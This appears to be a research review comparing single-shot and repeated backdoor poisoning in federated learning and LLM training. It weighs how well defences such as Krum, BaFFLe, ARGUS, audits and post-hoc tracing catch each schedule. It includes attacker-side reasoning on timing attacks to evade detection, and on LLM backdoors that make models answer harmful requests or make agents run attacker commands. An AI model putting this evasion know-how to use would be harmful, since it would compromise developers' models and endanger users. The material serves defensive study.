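| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10, single-shot | CIFAR-10, multi-shot | Handwriting, single-shot | Handwriting, multi-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% | 87.6% | 65.2% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Geometric median | 23.3% | 81.0% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 0.5% | 85.6% |
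| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| FoolsGold | 100.0% | 86.5% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0% | 11.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% | 0.5% | 66.9% |

The better schedule for the attacker depends on the defence. The single-shot attack did better on both datasets when the server averaged the updates. Norm clipping and the trimmed mean almost completely stopped the single-shot attack, but repeated poisoning remained effective. Under Krum, the single-shot attack was far more successful than repeated poisoning on CIFAR-10, while both failed on the handwriting dataset. In the benchmark, the attacker doesn't know which rule the server uses, so it could easily choose the wrong schedule.

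Dao and colleagues explain that the repeated attack poisoned only a modest share of each training batch, so its updates differed subtly from honest ones. The geometric median and trimmed mean even made repeated poisoning more successful than plain averaging did. One reason may be that a small biased value can move a trimmed mean further than it moves an average, as in the one-weight example.

The server's learning rate may also have contributed. The researchers set it to 0.1 for the defences that use one, so rules without one may have moved the model further in each round. The model would then learn and forget faster, which would fit the results for the median on CIFAR-10. Under the median, the success rate of repeated poisoning peaked at 90.9%, but the backdoor lasted only six rounds after the attack. Under plain averaging, the success rate peaked at 70.5% and the backdoor lasted 263 rounds.

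### Why Krum chose the scaled updates

A scaled update lies far from the honest ones, so Krum should reject it. Dao and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the number of attackers. The attackers' scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, and Krum tends to select updates with close neighbours.

This can only happen if the malicious group is large enough. Suppose a round has ten updates and the server sets f to 3, so that Krum compares each update with its five nearest neighbours. If three updates are malicious, each has only two others nearby, so Krum also counts its distances to three honest updates and selects an honest update instead. If six are malicious, each has five close neighbours, while each honest update has only three and Krum also counts its distances to two malicious ones, so it selects a malicious update. With five of each, Krum counts one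 distant neighbour for every update, and the outcome depends on which group is more tightly packed.

Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, so it applies only when attackers make up less than half of the round's participants. Other defences depend on similar conditions. *FAROS* (2026), for example, assumes that most of the selected participants are honest.

Random selection would rarely break that condition in a system like this one. With ten malicious participants out of 100 and ten places per round, attackers would take at least half the places in only about one round in 1,500. All ten would be selected together about once in 17 trillion rounds, so the benchmark's single-shot attack depends on forcing them into the same round. If all 100 members of a consortium took part in every round, the ten attackers would always be together, but they would be alongside 90 honest participants. A group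 that small could not get Krum to choose one of its updates just by making them close to each other.

The paper does not state how many honest updates were in the attacked round, which makes the Krum result hard to apply to other systems. The attack succeeded only 0.8% of the time under the trimmed mean, which is also hard to reconcile with a very large malicious group. Trimming removes less than half of the values at each end, so if attackers made up half the round and pushed a weight in the same direction, some of their values should have remained in the average.

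Krum should reject a single scaled update because no other updates resemble it. But attackers can also shape updates to look ordinary, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum was then very likely to choose a malicious update, even if the attacker controlled only a tiny share of 1,000 participants. Krum's advantage against repeated poisoning is therefore not guaranteed.

### How far the benchmark results go

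The benchmark's single-shot attack involved several participants. This matters little with plain averaging, because one participant can replace the model alone, but much more when a defence limits each participant's influence or looks for groups of similar updates.

The success measure is also a poor fit for a one-round attack. Dao and colleagues define it as the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack window, but don't explain which 30 rounds they used for the single-shot attack. The average doesn't show how quickly a backdoor faded, and they report backdoor lifespans under each defence only for repeated poisoning.

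A repeated attack can also produce a strong backdoor despite a low average success rate. Under the robust learning rate, repeated poisoning on CIFAR-10 had a success rate that averaged 11.3% but peaked at 100%. The backdoor's recorded lifespan was 97 rounds, so it must have become much stronger again after the attack ended.

Some defences also reduce main-task accuracy too much to be useful. The researchers measured this by training models from scratch under each rule, without any attack. The figures appear to be for CIFAR-10, because the accuracy under plain averaging is close to that of the original CIFAR-10 model.

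| Aggregation rule | Main-task accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% |
| Geometric median | 68.9% |
| Krum | 68.2% |
| Median | 54.1% |
| Robust learning rate | 27.9% |
| FoolsGold | 10.2% |

Norm clipping seems to offer a good trade-off against a single-shot attack, since it reduced the attack's success to zero and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. The robust learning rate also stopped the attack, but it made the model lose most of its usefulness. With FoolsGold, the model did no better than guessing among ten classes, so its attack results may be of little use for predicting how FoolsGold would perform in a working system.

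Robust rules can lose accuracy because they discard unusual honest updates along with malicious ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw this loss even without an attack. Their next-word model reached 19.3% accuracy with averaging and 16.2% with a median-based rule.

The comparison of the two schedules under these defences also covers only fixed triggers. The researchers separately tested the repeated attack with triggers that the attacker optimised to fool the model. One type reached a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 under every rule except the robust learning rate, where it reached 60.8%. But optimised triggers could fool the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before the attacker poisoned anything, and a filter that removes poisoned updates can't fix that weakness.

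A later version of the benchmark adds that most backdoor attacks need too much training time and computation to meet deadlines a server could impose. Such deadlines could block an attack under either schedule, regardless of how the update looks.

### Catching many small updates

Repeated poisoning is not always hard to filter. Lian and colleagues also tested defences against their four randomly selected attackers, who would have sent about 80 unscaled updates on average over 200 rounds. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when all the attackers used the complete trigger. FLAME groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise. FLTrust compares each update with one the server calculates from its own clean data.

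| Defence | Malicious updates accepted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| FLTrust | 63.5% | 20.6% |
| FLAME | 21.8% | 27.7% |
| Clipping with noise | 100% | 71.5% |

Clipping limits the size of each update but rejects none, so it did little against malicious updates that were not especially large. Multi-Krum compared the updates with one another and rejected nearly all the malicious ones. Small poisoned updates can therefore differ from benign ones in ways other than size, although this experiment did not include a single-shot attack for comparison.

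The results for FLAME differ greatly between studies. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, FLAME caught only 11.5% of malicious updates in the repeated CIFAR-10 attack, and the backdoor worked 84.2% of the time. FLAME also flagged 39.3% of updates in rounds without an attacker. The benchmark had ten malicious participants instead of four and used different training settings. Either difference might explain the gap.

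Multi-Krum also did well on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, catching 83% of malicious updates, but it caught only 26.3% on handwriting. Both figures are optimistic because the researchers gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would have to guess.

A filter that catches only some poisoned updates may not stop a repeated attack. If it removes 11.5% of 300, about 265 still reach the model. If the server excluded participants after their first detection, an attacker would have a stronger reason to poison only once, but the server would also exclude many honest participants if false alarms were common.

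### What secure aggregation hides

All of these defences require the server to see individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides. Under secure aggregation, the server can't measure the size of one participant's update, find the median for a weight, calculate distances between updates or compare a participant's update with its earlier ones. The server can ask participants to clip their own updates, but a malicious participant can ignore the request.

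In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues described building anomaly detection into secure aggregation efficiently as a difficult open problem. One possible solution is a range proof, which lets a participant prove that its update is within a limit without revealing the update. Sun and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers were still working on making such proofs efficient enough. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) instead combines secure aggregation with a distance-based rule like Krum. Some schemes of this kind give up some privacy by revealing the distances between participants' updates.

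Even without these additions, a single large update may cause a visible jump in the total. If m honest updates are equally large and point in unrelated directions, their average is only 1/√m times as large as one update. If an attacker replaces the shared model with one that differs from the old model by as much as an honest local model would, the shared model moves about √m times as far as usual, or ten times as far with 100 participants in the round.

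The jump in the global model would be less obvious early in training, when the model normally changes more in each round. Even a clear jump would not show which client was the attacker, but the server could discard the round and continue from the previous model. Repeated unscaled poisoning would usually cause no such jump, so secure aggregation hides it more completely than it hides model replacement.

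## Does poisoning only once arouse less suspicion among participants and auditors?

Poisoning only once helps an attacker avoid checks that are more likely to catch repeated poisoning, such as random audits, reputation scores and attempts to trace attackers after training. It helps less against participants who compare each new shared model with earlier ones, because a backdoor added in one round changes the model abruptly. Most tests of these checks used repeat attackers, so the evidence for the advantage of poisoning once comes partly from calculation.

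### One act or many

Suppose an auditor has the same chance, d, of catching each poisoned step, independently of the others. The chance of catching at least one of k poisoned steps is

1 − (1 − d)^k

In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, the source of the Markov model discussed earlier, the owner of the model being trained audits a random 10% of training steps and recognises 90% of the poisoned steps it audits. d is therefore 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

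| Poisoned steps | Chance that the owner catches at least one | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 38% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 61% | 9.1 |
| 20 | 85% | 18.2 |
| 50 | 99% | 45.5 |

As with filters, catching one poisoned step does not undo the others. The greater chance of being caught therefore hurts a repeat attacker mainly if the owner responds, for example by excluding the attacker or rechecking its earlier work.

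The formula also assumes that each poisoned step is caught or missed independently of the others. If the audit always recognised 90% of attackers and never recognised the other 10%, the chance of catching an attacker who poisoned ten steps would be 59% instead of 61%. It could never exceed 90%, however many steps the attacker poisoned.

The risk of detection also depends on how visible each poisoned update is. A random audit catches the attack mainly if the owner happens to pick the poisoned step, so a large update adds little risk. A filter based on update size, however, is more likely to catch a large update than a small one. If the filter has a 5% chance of catching each of 20 small updates, as in the earlier example, a single large update is safer only if the filter's chance of catching it is below 64%.

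### Random audits and penalties

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* tested audits on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 100 trainers, half of them malicious. The malicious trainers poisoned their step whenever the owner selected them. Without audits, the attack success rate was 99.52% after 10,000 steps. With audits and penalties it was 7.20%, and main-task accuracy stayed at about 80%.

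When the owner caught a trainer, it rejected the update and cut that trainer's selection weight by 20%. The audits added 2.76% to the computation, because each took about 30% as long as a training step and the owner checked one step in ten. However, the researchers simulated the audits, taking the recognition rate and computational overhead from their earlier work on a verification method.

Attack success fell further than the stated penalty seems to explain. Over 10,000 steps, each of the 100 trainers would get about 100 turns if selection stayed equal, so the owner would catch each malicious trainer about nine times. Nine cuts of 20% would leave each with 13% of its original weight, and the malicious half would still train more than one step in nine. At that share, the paper's Markov model gives a more than 60% chance that the backdoor is live. The simulation may have penalised attackers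 more harshly than the description suggests, perhaps by reducing the whole group's weight after each catch.

The penalty does little against an attacker who poisons only one step, whatever the right figure is for repeat attackers. Such an attacker has a 91% chance of escaping the audit. If the owner catches the step, the attacker loses that update and a fifth of its selection weight, which it did not plan to use again. If fifty attackers each poisoned one step, the owner would catch four or five on average, and penalising those would not affect the rest.

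The study did not test one-time attackers. Its attack needed two malicious steps to plant a working backdoor, which raises the chance of being caught from 9% for one step to 17% for two.

An owner worried about one-time attackers could audit more often, but would need to check 56% of steps to have an even chance of catching a single poisoned one. This would add about 17% to the computation. Auditing every step near the end of training would add less. Given the backdoor lifespan measured in the study, a single poisoned step could leave a working backdoor at the end of training only if it was among the last 28. Checking all 28 in a run of 1,000 steps would catch 90% of such attacks and add less than 1% to the computation. This works only if the owner knows roughly how long backdoors last, and it would take much more computation if they lasted for hundreds of steps.

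These audits work only if the owner can check a step against the data the trainer was supposed to use. A federated learning server does not have the participants' data, so it needs a different kind of check.

### Votes on each new model

In BaFFLe, a defence that Andreina and colleagues proposed in 2020, participants test the shared model on their own labelled data. After each round, the server sends the new model and the last 21 models it accepted to ten randomly chosen participants. For every class, each participant measures how often each model fails to recognise examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it.

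The participant then calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next. If the latest change is more of an outlier than recent changes were, the participant votes to reject the new model. If at least five of the ten vote to reject, the server discards the round and goes back to the previous model.

Measuring the error rate for each class separately makes the check more sensitive. Suppose a participant has 500 pictures, 50 of them cars, and the model usually misclassifies four of the cars. If it misclassifies 12 after a poisoned round, the error rate for cars rises from 8% to 24%, while the overall error rate rises by only 1.6 percentage points.

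Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe against model-replacement attacks by single participants on a stable CIFAR-10 model. With the settings above, the participants' votes caught every attack and rejected between 2.1% and 2.9% of honest rounds. The false-alarm rate was still below 5% when the server also voted, using a small data set of its own. A server that checked the model alone rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds, which suggests that the variety of the participants' data is useful.

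The perfect detection rate is based on only 15 attacks, three in each of five runs. A defence that missed one attack in ten would still have about a 20% chance of catching all 15. The result also depended on how many past models participants received. On the handwriting task, BaFFLe caught every attack when participants compared the latest change with 20 earlier ones, but none when they compared it with only ten.

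This check is well suited to catching an abrupt one-round attack. Near convergence, honest training changes the error rates only slightly from round to round, so the side effects of replacing the whole model stand out. If an attacker spreads the same change over many rounds, each step may fall within the usual variation. Each poisoned model that passes also joins the accepted models that later participants use for comparison, so the standard for a normal change can drift.

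An experiment with a simpler feedback check supports this reasoning. In *Never Too Late*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had three attackers poison five rounds of training on handwritten digits, with three honest rounds between attacks. The attack success rate reached about 94%. Their check, FedCav, raises an alarm when half of the participants report a much larger error than before, but it raised no alarm in any of the five poisoned rounds. FedCav does not look at classes separately, so BaFFLe might have done better.

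BaFFLe can miss a backdoor that has no side effects on ordinary inputs. The voters do not know the trigger, and in the CIFAR-10 tests none of them had pictures containing it. They noticed the attack only because it also changed the model's other errors. Andreina and colleagues tested only two attacks and suggest that other types of backdoor may need a different check.

An attacker who knows about the votes can try to avoid such side effects by testing the poisoned model on its own data before submitting it. This helped little in the experiments, because the attacker could not predict how the model would behave on other people's pictures. Participants missed 11% of these attacks in one of three ways of dividing the data and none in the other two. A server checking alone missed a third of the attacks in two of the three.

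Malicious voters are another weakness. In the hardest cases, up to half of the honest voters failed to recognise a poisoned model, and Andreina and colleagues estimate that the vote could then tolerate three malicious voters out of ten. If ten of 100 participants were malicious, random selection would put four or more of them among the voters in about one round in 120. An attacker who can choose the round but not the voters would rarely have that many malicious voters.

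Voting is also unreliable early in training, when honest updates change the error rates sharply and cause false alarms. The researchers therefore left it off for the first 500 rounds in one experiment. A one-time attacker could poison one of those rounds without facing a vote, although in their tests backdoors planted that early disappeared quickly.

BaFFLe works with secure aggregation because participants examine only the combined model. Their votes can therefore flag a bad round but not identify the participant responsible. If the server rejects the round, a one-time attacker can try again when next selected.

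Some later systems also track participants' reputations. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), participants measure the shared model's error on their own data. The server uses the results to adjust the reputations of those who trained in the previous round, then selects participants with high reputations. A lower reputation would keep a repeat attacker out of later rounds, but like a lower selection weight, it doesn't hinder an attacker who poisons only once.

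### Checks between neighbours

In peer-to-peer training, each participant sends its model directly to a few neighbours, which average it with their own, so no server combines the updates. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARGUS, a defence for this setting. In ARGUS, neighbours compare what they find in the same model.

Each participant first examines every model it receives. For each class, it searches for a small pattern that, when added to an image, makes the model choose that class. If it finds one that works well, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found in the same model. A real backdoor should lead them to similar patterns, because they are all reconstructing the same trigger. Uneven data can also make an honest model look suspicious, but neighbours then tend to find scattered and different patterns. The participant rejects the model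 if enough of the neighbours found a similar pattern.

The main tests had 16 participants, two of them malicious, and each exchanged models with three others.

| Task | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with ARGUS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very uneven data | 78.0% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-10, moderately uneven data | 72.4% | 1.7% |
| Handwriting | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 46.9% | 0.0% |

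Main-task accuracy stayed within five percentage points of an ideal defence given the attackers' identities. This depended on the comparison between neighbours. Participants relying on their own searches alone rejected 82% of all models on the most uneven CIFAR-10 data, compared with 14% when they also consulted one another. Training was slower, with each round taking 3.7 times as long on handwriting and nine times as long on Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes to search.

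Biswas and colleagues tested only attackers who sent poisoned models in every round. In a typical CIFAR-10 run, neighbours rejected about 83% of those models. If that rate applied to a single poisoned round, attacking only once would do little to avoid detection, because the first attempt would usually fail. The rate might differ for a single round, though, because it is an average over a whole run, and the neighbours' patterns matched less well in early rounds, before the backdoor had fully formed.

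ARGUS does rely on repetition to remove attackers. A participant starts to distrust a neighbour after rejecting its models twice in a row, and permanently ejects it after one more rejection in the next three rounds. Someone who poisons once and then behaves honestly would not be ejected, but an honest participant that absorbed the backdoor might be, because its own models would now contain the trigger. Biswas and colleagues accept this risk because an infected participant can keep spreading the backdoor for many rounds.

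They did run one experiment, without the defence, in which the attacker poisoned the first 100 rounds and then paused for 80. The attack success rate fell by only about 30 percentage points during the pause. This suggests that a backdoor can persist long after the attacker stops in peer-to-peer training, though poisoning 100 rounds is very different from poisoning one.

The defence also relies on each attacker having several honest neighbours who can compare their findings. In a ring of 16 participants with two attackers side by side, each attacker had only one honest neighbour. The attack's success rate was 48.5% for those two neighbours and averaged 5.7% for the other honest participants. ARGUS searches only for small patterns added to an image, so it does not cover backdoors triggered by ordinary features, such as a striped background.

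### Tracing an attack afterwards

An attacker who escapes notice during training may still leave evidence. Zeng and colleagues developed a way to trace a backdoor after someone has found an input that triggers it. The server runs this input through the shared model saved from each round and compares each output with the released model's. A sudden jump in similarity suggests that an attacker planted or strengthened the backdoor in that round.

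The server then looks for participants who took part in more than two of the suspicious rounds and subtracts their stored updates from the released model. In tests with the complete trigger, this reduced the attack success rate from 97.6% to 5.6% on handwritten digits and from 99.5% to 8.0% on pictures of clothing. Main-task accuracy fell by 1.6 and 5.3 percentage points, respectively.

Zeng and colleagues report that their method was about 80% accurate in identifying attack rounds and about 50% accurate in identifying attackers. The first figure is the share of flagged rounds that were attack rounds. With the complete trigger, the method found about 60% of the attack rounds when there were three, but only 35% to 48% when there were 12, because later attacks hardly changed a model that already had the backdoor. This suggests that a single abrupt attack would be relatively easy to date, although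 the researchers tested only repeated poisoning.

However, knowing which round was attacked does not reveal the attacker. The server selected ten of 100 participants per round, so correctly identifying one attack round leaves ten suspects. With five attack rounds, an attacker who took part in all of them stands out, because a given honest participant has a less than 1% chance of being in three or more. An attacker who acted only once leaves no such pattern. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if attackers appear no more often than honest participants, but they argue that attackers have a reason to return, since using different attackers each time planted a weaker backdoor in their tests.

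Even when attackers struck repeatedly, only 46% to 79% of the participants that the method flagged were attackers, depending on the test. A server that banned everyone flagged would therefore also exclude honest participants.

Stored individual updates offer another way to narrow down the suspects. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, give each participant an influence score for one misclassified input:

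s = −Σ αₜ ∇ℓₜ · gₜ

Here gₜ is the participant's update in round t and αₜ is the server's learning rate. The gradient ∇ℓₜ is the direction that most quickly increases the model's error when the attacker's answer is treated as correct. A high score means the participant's updates pushed the model towards the attacker's answer. Honest participants with many examples of that label can also score highly, so the server calculates a second score using a random input with the same label. Attackers tend to score high on the first and low on the second.

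This method does not require the attacker to participate again. A single update scaled by 100 adds a term 100 times as large as the unscaled update would, so it could produce a high score by itself. But the server must have stored the updates from that round. Jia and colleagues save updates only at selected checkpoints, so the exposure formula applies again, with d as the share of rounds stored. If the server stores a random 10% of rounds, it has a 10% chance of keeping the evidence of a one-time attack and a 65% chance of keeping at least some evidence of an attack repeated over ten rounds.

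Storing everything would close this gap but take up a lot of space. The next-word model in the 2018 experiments had 10 million weights, or about 40 megabytes at four bytes each. With 100 participants per round, keeping every update for 10,000 rounds would take about 40 terabytes, while keeping only the shared models would take 400 gigabytes. Stored updates would also weaken participants' privacy.

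Under secure aggregation, the server can't compute influence scores for individual participants. It can still store the shared models and, in ordinary versions of the protocol, a list of who took part in each round. With these records it could date an attack and look for repeat participants, but it couldn't identify a one-time attacker from the list. The server could also subtract the whole round's combined update. This would discard only one round of honest participants' work, but it might not remove the backdoor completely, because later training built on the poisoned model.

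Some newer systems try to restore accountability without exposing participants' updates. One of them, FedGT, uses group testing: the server tests combinations of participants to work out which individuals are malicious. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes FedGT as a way to isolate attackers under secure aggregation. A method that can identify an attacker within one round would be particularly useful against someone who attacks only once.

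Other designs deliberately protect first-time offenders. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) proposes a system that keeps even the list of participants in each round secret. Two servers jointly check each hidden update and reject it if it exceeds a size limit. After a rejection, a committee can reveal a code that links the violation to others by the same participant. A second committee can reveal the participant's identity only after a set number of linked violations, because a single oversized update may be an accident.

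If that number is more than one, a one-time attacker stays anonymous. The size check would still block a scaled-up update that exceeded the limit, so the attacker would fail to plant the backdoor. A poisoned update within the limit would pass as an ordinary contribution, and the system would never open it for investigation.

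## Do these findings hold for large language models?

The findings from small models only partly carry over to large language models. In the most direct comparison of schedules on a language model, a backdoor added in ten small injections survived later safety training, while one added in a single large injection did not. But the single injection also came earlier, so the result doesn't show that spreading an attack out makes it last. Other experiments suggest that a language model learns a backdoor about equally fast at very different stages of training, but needs several poisoned steps to do so.

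### One large injection or ten small ones

Ersoy and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights, training the existing model further on a narrower task, answering questions about finance. The attacker controlled the second of the model's four stages. When a harmful request contained the trigger, the backdoor made the model answer it instead of refusing.

Before the shared training began, the attacker trained a backdoor into its own copy of the model, altering only the layers it would later control. It then used the difference between the altered and original layers as a fixed change, which it added during the shared training either all at once at the start or in ten equal parts at different times.

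| | One injection | Ten injections |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | At the start | Every 25 steps, ending at step 250 |
| Fine-tuning steps after the last injection | 750 | 500 |
| Backdoor after safety training | Erased | Worked on more than 60% of harmful requests |

At the end of fine-tuning, the model poisoned in ten parts answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. A model fine-tuned without an attack gave unsafe answers 20% of the time, so the backdoor does not account for all of the 94%. The attack barely changed the model's error on finance examples held back from training. The researchers then trained the models to refuse harmful requests, for 500 steps at a tenth of the earlier learning rate. They conclude that repeated injection is stealthier and more robust than a single injection.

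However, splitting the injection into ten parts gave it less time to fade. The single injection had 750 steps of fine-tuning before safety training began, while the ten parts had about 612 on average, and the last had 500. The spacing itself may also have helped, because the other participants' layers kept training alongside the partly poisoned ones and could adapt to them. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

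This does make it unlikely that the single injection was too weak to begin with. The attacker had prepared its change on the same starting model, and no averaging diluted it. Adding all of it at the start therefore turned the shared model into exactly the backdoored model the attacker had trained, and the backdoor weakened only afterwards.

A single full injection at step 250 would show how much of the difference comes from timing. The appendix compares other sizes and spacings, but its text doesn't describe a late single injection. The researchers compared the best of several repeated schedules with an untuned single injection, which favours repetition. They used one model and one fine-tuning dataset, and left the search for the best size and frequency to future work. In federated learning, late injections tend to last longer than early ones, so a later single injection might have done better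 here too.

A single large change could also be easier for other participants to notice. Existing pipeline systems pass intermediate results from stage to stage without checking them. *SENTINEL* proposes trusted verifiers between the stages, which can trace faulty results to the stage that produced them. A full injection changes a stage's output more abruptly than each of ten partial ones, so a check for sudden changes should catch it more easily. At the start of training, though, a verifier has little earlier output for comparison. Ersoy and colleagues left defences to later work.

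### Poisoned batches in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of building a language model, in which it learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. An attacker can poison this phase by publishing text, without taking part in the training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) scattered poisoned documents at random through the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not noticeably weaken the attack.

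To test timing, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Its developers trained it on 143,000 batches of text and published copies saved during training. The researchers took the copies from batches 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 and trained each on ten more batches of entirely poisoned text. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German.

All three copies needed about four batches to learn the backdoor well. The researchers had given them the same low learning rate to isolate the effect of earlier clean training. When they restored the original rates, the number of batches was roughly the same, although the results for the earliest copy were noisier. The amount of clean text a model had already seen therefore had little effect on how quickly it learned the backdoor.

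Four batches are still four training steps, each with 1,024 poisoned texts, so a single step would probably have planted a much weaker backdoor. Other tests on Pythia also suggest this. When the researchers put more poisoned texts in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that it needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned text, however much poison each step contains. Concentrating all the poison in one step would then be inefficient, although the model needed extra poisoned texts only when they made up a large part of each batch.

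In the same study, the researchers gave the copy from batch 142,000 five poisoned batches, equal to 0.0035% of Pythia's training, and then completed the original schedule with 995 batches of clean text. The attack success rate declined slowly and roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. If the rate fell by 10 points between the 10th and 100th clean batches, it would fall by about another 10 by the 1,000th.

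The researchers measured this decline only from the last of the three copies. A backdoor planted at batch 35,000 would have to survive 108,000 clean batches, more than 100 times as many as in the test. The learning rate would also be higher for most of those batches, so each would change the model more. The experiment shows that a model can learn a backdoor early in pretraining, but it did not test whether that backdoor would last to the end.

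In a separate set of tests, Souly and colleagues took the copy from the halfway point, poisoned it until the backdoor worked almost every time, and then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. How fast the backdoor faded depended on how they had mixed the poison into the batches. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A comparison of attack schedules could therefore depend on when researchers measure the result. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about which schedule makes a backdoor last longest.

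### Why earlier poisoning may be easier to hide

Immediately after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Training on clean data soon corrected this, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. Souly and colleagues therefore see poisoning earlier as an advantage for the attacker, because the backdoor is harder to detect once similar phrases no longer trigger it.

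This finding is compatible with the federated evidence in favour of late attacks, which is about how long a backdoor lasts rather than how well it stays hidden. Clean training removes the side effects first and the backdoor later, so an attacker who wants the backdoor to be both lasting and hidden would want enough clean training to remove the side effects but not the backdoor. The attack can still come late. In the Pythia test, the side effects faded within the last 995 batches, less than 1% of the training run. The same reasoning applies to federated learning, where a scaled update can lower main-task accuracy until honest training restores it.

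Poisoned text also gives an attacker less control than a scaled update does, because the model's developer sets the size of each training step. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which reduces the effect of late text, whether poisoned or clean. An attacker who supplies only text cannot enlarge the resulting updates to compensate.

Someone who publishes poisoned text online normally can't choose when a model will train on it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that poisoned documents end up at random positions in the training data. The Pythia timing test used several fully poisoned batches in a row, which better represents an attacker with access to the training process. Each of those training steps also used only poisoned data, whereas a poisoned federated update shares its round with honest updates.

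### The start or end of fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also varied the timing of poison while fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They placed the poisoned examples at the start, at the end or at random throughout, alongside an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse.

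Poisoned examples placed at the end of training worked about as well as those spread throughout, provided there were at least 100 of them. Those placed at the start were mostly ineffective because the harmless examples that followed gradually weakened the backdoor. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero. This fits the finding from federated learning that later attacks last longer.

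Two other results complicate the comparison. When the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, poisoned examples at the end became much less effective because the last steps barely changed the model. With only 20 poisoned examples, the attack worked at the start but not at the end. These examples and their 20 matching refusals would fill little more than one batch of 32, so this test came closest to a single-step attack. The researchers could not explain the result, but they suspect that fine-tuning on harmless examples makes the backdoor harder to learn.

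Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 poisoned examples, and the backdoor never appeared. When they mixed the same examples with 100,000 similar clean ones, the backdoor worked 72% of the time. Extra training on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect. With the total held at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all of them were.

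Clarke and colleagues offer a possible explanation. If every example contains both the task and the trigger, the model cannot learn which of them calls for the unusual behaviour. Clean examples of the same task show that it is the trigger. A fully poisoned batch might therefore teach a backdoor less effectively than a mixed one. Fully poisoned batches did work in the Pythia test, perhaps because each text switched from English to German at the trigger, which provided a contrast within the text. Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data, so their results do not show whether clean data that arrives after the poison would also strengthen a backdoor.

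### Whether later training removes the backdoor

A language model usually goes through several more phases after pretraining, so a backdoor has to survive other kinds of training as well as more of the same kind. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 2,000 examples reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. In a similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 examples reduced the rate to below 30%. In both tests, the training directly countered the backdoor's output, German text, which may have made the backdoor unusually easy to remove.

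Newer evidence shows that some backdoors survive further training on clean data. Hu and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion weights from scratch, with poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining text. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The table shows the results for the largest model when the trigger was one that could occur in an ordinary request.

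| Phase of clean training just completed | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Learning from example answers | 92.0% |
| Learning from preferences between answers | 91.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on command-line tasks | 92.7% |

These figures are generous because they count a request as a success if the agent runs the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A success rate of about 8% per attempt could produce a figure of 92.7%. The result also depended heavily on the kind of poison. The final figure was 10.5% with a rare trigger, and the ordinary trigger worked only 3.2% of the time when the poisoned documents were written in a different form.

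Hu and colleagues spread their poisoned data throughout pretraining, so their experiment shows that a spread-out attack can last, but it doesn't show whether a concentrated one would. They note that many developers now add a phase between pretraining and fine-tuning that gives more weight to high-quality text, and that nobody knows whether poison persists differently in that phase.

### How the backdoor signal changes in federated fine-tuning

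Less is known about federated fine-tuning of language models. *FedGraph* (2026) describes the impact of backdoors there as underexplored. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, every participant followed the rules, but some unknowingly held poisoned data. The researchers measured how strongly this data influenced the shared model in each round. They subtracted the average update of participants with clean data from that of participants with poisoned data, and treated the result as the direction of the backdoor. If b is the part of the combined update that lies in this direction and r is the rest, the strength of the backdoor signal is

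|b|² / |r|²

If b has length 3 and r has length 4, for instance, the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56.

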